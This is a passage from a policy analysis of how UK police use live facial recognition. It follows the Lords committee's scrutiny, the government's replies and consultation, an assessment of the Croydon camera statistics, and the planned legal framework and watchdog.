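Malthouse also cited the courts as a safeguard, saying that defendants could call experts to challenge a tool, as motorists had once challenged speed cameras, and that judges had already examined LFR in the Bridges case. Hamwee replied in the November debate that a case reaches court only if someone has the determination and money to bring it, and that a judgment is not a systematic evaluation.

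Lord Hope of Craighead, a retired judge, described an appeal he had presided over, brought by a man convicted on evidence from an early form of facial recognition. Because of problems with legal aid, the man had been unable to get an expert to challenge it. The court set the conviction aside, and a second jury convicted him at a retrial where he had expert help. The case supports both sides, since the court corrected the unfairness, but only after a conviction. Many tools are never examined in court at all, because a score used to send officers to a particular street, or to put someone on a list for closer attention, may never become evidence at a trial.

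The government plans a biometrics law but has announced no equivalent for predictive scores or evidence summaries. Forces using these tools rely on general law and guidance. The College of Policing's *New technology guidance and APPs published* announced national guidance on data ethics and data-driven technologies, and a written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Police* told forces to give "due regard" to the principles for using AI. The campaign group Liberty argues for a single framework, enforced by a regulator, that can adapt to new tools. Its proposal is close to the committee's original scheme.

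The proposal to give specialist ethics committees a basis in law has made less progress. The committee admired the West Midlands model, but Hamwee said only a few other forces had anything similar. She thought ethical review could change what the police did, and cited a review that had apparently led the Met to remove about 1,000 young black men from its gangs matrix, a database of suspected gang members.

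Malthouse liked local ethics committees but saw no need for a national one, and asked whether Parliament wasn't already "the national ethics committee". Hamwee doubted that members of Parliament were qualified for that role. Sharpe argued that a statutory ethics panel might weaken democracy by overriding locally elected officials. Sharpe's criticism would be fair if the panel were national and had a veto, but Lord Clement-Jones had told peers that the proposal was for local or regional committees. A law could require every police force to have one without making its advice binding.

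Forces still make their own arrangements. *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reported in November that independent experts would examine how the county's police use AI.

### Fewer bodies

The committee counted more than 30 bodies and programmes, so it proposed a single, independent national body with a statutory basis and its own budget. It also wanted one place where a police officer could find all the relevant law and guidance. Baroness Shackleton asked Malthouse whether there was a "Rosetta Stone" to explain the existing arrangements, and he said there was a chart. She then asked how the bodies ensured they all applied the same rules. He said that regulators' codes provided some consistency, but that the 30 bodies did not meet to co-ordinate and that such meetings would be difficult to organise.

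Sharpe accepted that there was a risk of overlap and confusion. In the same speech he told peers that a complaint about police technology could go to the police inspectorate, the police complaints body, the Equality and Human Rights Commission or the Information Commissioner, depending on the nature of the complaint. A person who does not know how a tool reached its result may not be able to tell which one to approach.

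The government of the day had already made one person both biometrics commissioner and surveillance camera commissioner. It then proposed to simplify the arrangements further in a data protection bill, which Clement-Jones said would abolish the surveillance camera role. Parliament never passed the bill. William Webster now oversees both fields, and Statewatch reported that he had found forces were buying powerful technology without fully understanding it. His office had found "no evidence" that they followed the national decision-making model for such purchases.

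The January 2026 white paper sets out a much larger reorganisation. A new National Police Service would absorb the National Crime Agency, Counter Terrorism Policing and the regional organised crime units, according to RUSI's *Police.AI*. It would also become the one body responsible for police procurement and for data and technology policy. PoliceAI is due to move into it from the College. The government set up PoliceAI first because, unlike the wider reform, it did not need new legislation.

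This would deal with some of the fragmentation that Lewis and Primarolo complained about in 2021. Suppliers would have fewer organisations to approach, and one team could test a product on behalf of 43 forces. But the merger would not simplify police oversight, because it combines bodies that investigate crime with PoliceAI, which helps forces adopt technology. Simplifying oversight would depend on the separate body that the government announced in November 2026.

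The House of Commons Home Affairs Committee will also consider the proposals for national procurement, as part of an inquiry into police technology that it opened on 25 November (*New inquiry*, 2026). The announcement notes that attempts to modernise the Police National Database had failed to meet acceptable standards of time, cost and quality, and had been abandoned.

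## How did the committee press for a law on live facial recognition, and what has the government promised?

The committee returned to live facial recognition (LFR) at the end of 2023. Hamwee wanted to pursue some unresolved issues from the 2022 report before the committee's membership changed. The committee had time for only one session of oral evidence, held on 12 December and transcribed in the Justice and Home Affairs Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023).

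Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, was also the NPCC's national lead for facial recognition. Mark Travis was temporary deputy chief constable of South Wales Police. Their forces were the only two with their own LFR equipment, although South Wales had lent its equipment to Northamptonshire and Essex.

### The police evidence

Baroness Chakrabarti asked where the police got their authority to use LFR. The Met's published legal mandate cited the Human Rights Act, the Equality Act and the Data Protection Act, but she pointed out that these Acts constrain police powers rather than create them. Chiswick agreed that no legislation specifically authorised LFR. She said the Met relied on the common law, which the courts had found sufficient in Bridges, and on College of Policing guidance and its own policies.

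Travis said his force had a "very clear focus" on the most serious crime and vulnerability. But both forces fill their watchlists by category, such as people wanted for violent offences. A senior officer approves the deployment, though no officer considers each person individually. This troubled Karen Yeung, a professor of law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, who thought the state should justify every use of coercive power against an individual. She said the Met had put 9,700 images on the watchlist for one deployment at Oxford Circus.

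Chiswick replied that London has many wanted offenders and that what counts as serious depends on the place. Prolific shoplifting, for example, is serious to a shopkeeper on Oxford Street. That is a fair reason to look for shoplifters, but if the meaning of "serious" changes with location, the word does little to limit who goes on a list.

The best evidence for national rules came from the 2023 British Grand Prix at Silverstone, where Northamptonshire Police borrowed cameras and operators from South Wales Police and used them under a different policy from South Wales's own. Chakrabarti said that only 234 of the 790 people on the watchlist were wanted for arrest, and that Northamptonshire's chief constable had said he was looking for protesters. Travis had authorised the loan, but Northamptonshire chose the names. He said Northamptonshire had feared that people would endanger lives by getting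 into a dangerous area. He also said that South Wales had not used LFR for protests and did not intend to do so routinely, although its cameras had been running at the 2018 protest where Bridges encountered them.

Lord Blunkett asked who trained the officers. Chiswick said that the Met had seven specialists, who briefed everyone else before each deployment, and that the supplier, NEC, had trained the trainers. She thought a national programme was a good idea but said the police were "not quite there yet". Lord Filkin asked whether the two forces had completed a record under the government's algorithmic transparency standard. Travis said that South Wales exceeded the criteria, but the committee learned after several more questions that neither force had registered. Chiswick promised to raise it with the national board that week.

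Filkin also asked whether the police could link many cameras and search the whole of London at once. Yeung said this was already technically possible. Chiswick doubted it would work, because existing cameras are mounted too high to capture faces well and an officer has to be nearby to respond to a match. Police could avoid both problems by installing new cameras in places they already patrol, and less than two years later the Met did something similar in Croydon. Travis said that moving from a van to fixed infrastructure would be "a big step" and would need clear direction.

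### The 2024 letter and the reply

*Letter dated 26 January 2024 from Baroness Hamwee* (2024) set out the committee's conclusions for the Home Secretary, James Cleverly. Members accepted that live facial recognition might help to catch criminals. But The Independent's *Police widening use of live facial scanning with no clear legal grounds* reported that they found no clear legal foundation for its use, no rigorous standards and no consistency in training. They wanted Parliament to authorise a framework for deployment, with independent scrutiny and rules that could cope with new technology. New Zealand Security Magazine's *UK Lords Committee questions legality of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) quoted Hamwee's warning that forces might soon link cameras to "trawl large populations, such as Greater London".

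According to Computer Weekly's *Lords question legality of police facial recognition*, the committee also wanted compulsory statutory criteria for watchlists, and national rules or guidelines on how forces judge whether scanning a crowd is necessary and proportionate. It asked how the police defined serious crime and whether an independent third party should approve watchlists. It told ministers not to wait for another court case.

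Parliament published *Government's response to the Committee's letter of 26 January 2024* (UK Government, 2024) on 25 March. Ministers used the phrase "comprehensive legal framework" six times, according to Computer Weekly's *Government dismisses Lords' concerns over facial recognition*. The policing minister, Chris Philp, had just used the same phrase in a letter to the campaign group Privacy International, which had raised its own concerns about the technology (Philp, 2024).

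Ministers responded to each recommendation by arguing either that existing oversight was enough or that they were already doing what the committee asked. They thought police forces were best placed to decide who went on a watchlist. They also said that police could look for less serious offenders during a deployment aimed at the most serious crimes. They cited the Divisional Court, which had seen a potential public benefit in including everyone wanted on a warrant.

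### The dispute over the law

Police and ministers argued that the common law gives officers a general power to prevent and detect crime, and that using a camera to look for wanted people falls within it. Data protection, equality and human rights law limit how officers use that power. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the rules on watchlists and locations too loose, but ministers said College guidance had since filled the gap and independent testing now satisfied the equality duty.

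This is a reasonable answer to what the court decided, though Chiswick's summary of Bridges was a little generous. The Divisional Court had found the common law power sufficient, and nobody disputed this on appeal, but South Wales Police still lost. New guidance may be enough for a camera van in a shopping street, but this is less clear for permanent or linked cameras, since the judges had refused to rule on nationwide use.

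Hamwee asked publicly whether LFR was "actually legal". The committee's evidence did not show that it was illegal, and I don't think the letter depends on that. The letter's stronger argument was about who should set the limits, since the police largely wrote the rules for their own use of an intrusive power. Silverstone had shown how much those rules could differ between forces. Yeung told the committee that the UK was an outlier among democracies. The European Union was then about to ban most police use of LFR, with exceptions for specific serious crimes if a judge approved.

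### From "comprehensive" to "needed"

Labour replaced the Conservatives in government in July 2024. That November the new policing minister, Diana Johnson, promised to discuss facial recognition with the police and its critics but did not commit to new rules. On 8 July 2025 the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, told the Lords committee that "a new framework is needed". According to Computer Weekly's *UK to create ‘governance framework’ for police facial recognition*, she said that many officers were worried about using live facial recognition without one. She did not say whether the framework would be statutory. The Home Office denied that its position had changed.

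Lord Foster of Bath, who had succeeded Hamwee as chair, told Cooper there was "a real question" about the legality of the Met's plan to fix LFR cameras to street furniture in Croydon. He thought neither the common law nor Bridges covered it. His committee then urged ministers to explain when the framework would arrive and what form it would take.

Meanwhile more forces began using LFR. Ministers counted four in early 2024, and by July 2026 around 18 used it in some form. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the government announced ten LFR vans for seven forces in 2025, and Bedfordshire had lent its vans to Cambridgeshire.

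Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation* describes the July 2026 hearing at which Cooper's successor, Shabana Mahmood, appeared before the committee. The government had consulted on a new law and had confirmed its plans in the King's Speech in May, but it had not said what the law would contain. Foster pointed out that the consultation had closed five months earlier and asked her to explain "why it's all taking so long". He also asked why, if legislation mattered so much, she had allowed the police to move from mobile to fixed cameras without it.

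Mahmood replied that a legal basis already existed and that the new law was needed so that all 43 forces could apply the technology consistently. She was still settling the policy because she wanted rules that would last, and she said more would follow later in the year. This only partly answered Foster, because fast-changing technology is a good reason to draft carefully but does not explain why expansion could not wait for the drafting. By this point the government and the committee agreed that Parliament should legislate, but ministers had never accepted that the police lacked legal authority in the meantime.

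### What the Croydon figures establish

The Met ran its fixed cameras in Croydon from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people passed them, and the police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 people. Those arrested included suspects wanted for rape, kidnap and sexual assault. The Met reported that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than the previous year, and that offences linked to violence against women and girls were down 21%. The government cited the arrests and both falls in crime as evidence of success when it announced its plans for legislation.

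The arrests are good evidence that the cameras can find wanted people. Measuring the system's accuracy also requires knowing how many alerts were false and how many people on the watchlist walked past without triggering one.

Chiswick told the committee in 2023 that, based on the National Physical Laboratory's tests, the Met expected one false alert for every 6,000 faces with watchlists of the size it used. At that rate, 470,000 passers-by would produce about 78 false alerts. If each arrest followed one correct alert and there were no other correct alerts, 31% of all alerts would be wrong. With the same number of arrests but only two false alerts, the share would be about 1%.

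The police have better evidence on this point from elsewhere. Chiswick said the Met had done much better than the laboratory's rate, with two false alerts in 19 deployments. Travis said South Wales had scanned 819,943 people in a year without a false alert, where the laboratory's rate would have produced about 137. These are impressive results, but a force can also reduce false alerts by raising the threshold or shortening the watchlist, and a system that never raised an alert would produce no false ones. To measure how many wanted people the cameras miss, somebody has to put known volunteers on a watchlist and count how many the cameras pick out.

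The arrest figure also does not show how many of these people the police would have caught anyway, or how many of the arrests led to a conviction. Ministers argued in 2024 that comparing arrests with faces scanned undervalues LFR, since it may deter crime as well. That is plausible, and the 10.5% fall is the kind of evidence that would support it, but a comparison with the previous year cannot separate the effect of the cameras from that of other changes. When the Met took its vans to Croydon in December 2023, Chiswick described LFR as one tactic in a wider police operation there. Crime might also have fallen across London, or moved to streets without cameras.

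A comparison with similar town centres would help. If crime there had fallen by 8% over the same months, for example, the cameras could account for about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall. If crime had risen there by 3%, the apparent effect would be larger than the Met's figure. Choosing the cameras' operating days at random would be better still.

### The consultation and the government's plan

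The consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. It covered facial recognition, other biometrics and "similar technologies" that police use openly. Computer Weekly reported that the consultation excluded covert use, which already has its own legislation, and that the Home Office expected a new law to take about two years to get through Parliament. Liberty asked the government to stop expanding facial recognition while it consulted.

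The Home Office's accompanying *Options assessment* described existing oversight as a patchwork that was "fragmented and difficult to understand", which was close to what the committee had been saying since 2022. It also reported that two in three people in a national survey supported police use of facial recognition. Chiswick had told the committee that support falls in some communities, so the national figure may not reassure people in the places where police use LFR most.

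The Information Commissioner welcomed the promise of greater clarity but insisted that data protection law must stay central (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, ICO, 2026). The government's reviewer of terrorism law agreed that the current rules gave neither the police nor the public enough confidence (*Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6*, Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation, 2026). In March 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is separate from Foster's committee, asked how many times the police had acted on an identification that proved wrong. Its letter, on the UK Parliament website, cited a Guardian report that police had arrested an Asian man for a burglary 100 miles away after a facial recognition error.

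The government published its response on 4 November 2026, nearly nine months after the consultation closed. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the government received 1,261 completed online submissions and 588 emails, and did not treat them as representative of the public. The Home Office said the new statutory framework would give the police and other public bodies specific obligations and specific powers to use these technologies. This meets the committee's main demand of 2024.

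The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) sets out the main promises:

- Police use of facial recognition must be proportionate and led by intelligence, so that officers use it only where they believe wanted people could be present.
- All technologies that law enforcement uses must undergo rigorous, independent testing for bias by age, gender or race.
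- A statutory code of practice will set standards that every force must follow. Businesses that use facial recognition against crime will have a separate code.
- A new independent body will take over and extend the work of existing watchdogs. In extreme cases it could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

The effect of the intelligence rule will depend on its wording. In a city the size of London, officers can nearly always believe that a wanted person might be in a busy street. The word "wanted" also needs a definition. The Home Office praised the use of facial recognition at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, where police stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions. Police had reasons to monitor the other 79 but, on these figures, did not need to arrest them. A strict reading of the new rule might exclude them from a watchlist,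 which the government presumably does not intend.

The government also has not settled how serious an offence must be to justify using LFR. Sarah Jones, the policing minister and a Croydon MP, said she would not expect the police to use it to find her over an unpaid parking fine, according to TechRadar's *Civil liberty groups say the UK police's live facial recognition tech*. Offences such as shoplifting, which the committee had raised in 2024, are harder cases.

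The injunction is a stronger sanction than anything in the College's guidance, but the new body would have to persuade a judge to grant it, and the government has reserved it for extreme cases. Routine compliance will probably depend more on whether the body can inspect forces and see their records. The government promised testing in response to the bias that the Home Office disclosed in December 2025. The department said forces could start using a new, independently tested algorithm for retrospective searches in 2027.

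### The replies and the bill

William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, was very supportive of the general direction in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but he wanted more detail on seven matters. These included which safeguards would be in the Act and which in the code, how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough money. The division between Act and code matters because ministers can usually revise a code more easily than an Act. Webster had also seen differences in practice between forces at recent deployments, which suggests that the College's guidance has not produced the consistency ministers claimed for it in 2024.

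The government's announcement quoted one police representative, Al Murray, director of PoliceAI. He welcomed a clearer framework and said that technology brings the greatest benefits when it comes with strong safeguards. The Home Office did not include a statement from the NPCC. Chiswick, then the NPCC's national lead, told the committee in 2023 that she wanted "to be overseen by a body with teeth", so the proposed watchdog is at least consistent with her request.

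Civil liberties groups were less satisfied. TechRadar reported that privacy campaigners still called the cameras "an indiscriminate tool". They object partly to scanning everyone to find a few people, and a law authorising LFR would not remove that objection. Digital rights groups had already sent the Home Office a list of the minimum protections they wanted, as Computer Weekly's *Civil society* (2026) reported that June.

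The government intends to put the framework into its Police Reform Bill. On 17 November Webster was still waiting for ministers to lay the bill before Parliament, so Biometric Update seems to have been mistaken when it wrote in July that Mahmood had introduced it. Until ministers introduce the bill, there is no text to check the promises against.

It is still unclear whether the law will cover more than biometrics. JUSTICE (2026), a law reform charity, wanted it to cover any policing tool that classifies people, profiles them or infers information about them, which would include many risk scores. The government has described a narrower framework for biometrics, facial recognition and similar technologies, and refers to "overt surveillance". A score that software calculates from someone's criminal record does not fit easily into any of these categories. Webster said Parliament should be able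 to add other technologies later, but on the current description, the law would not at first cover most of the predictive tools the committee examined in 2021.

Police use has kept growing in the meantime. The government is spending £11 million to triple the number of LFR vans. On 20 November, 16 days after the government promised the new law, Big Brother Watch (2026) criticised the Met for a trial in which 100 officers can scan people's faces on the street with handheld devices.
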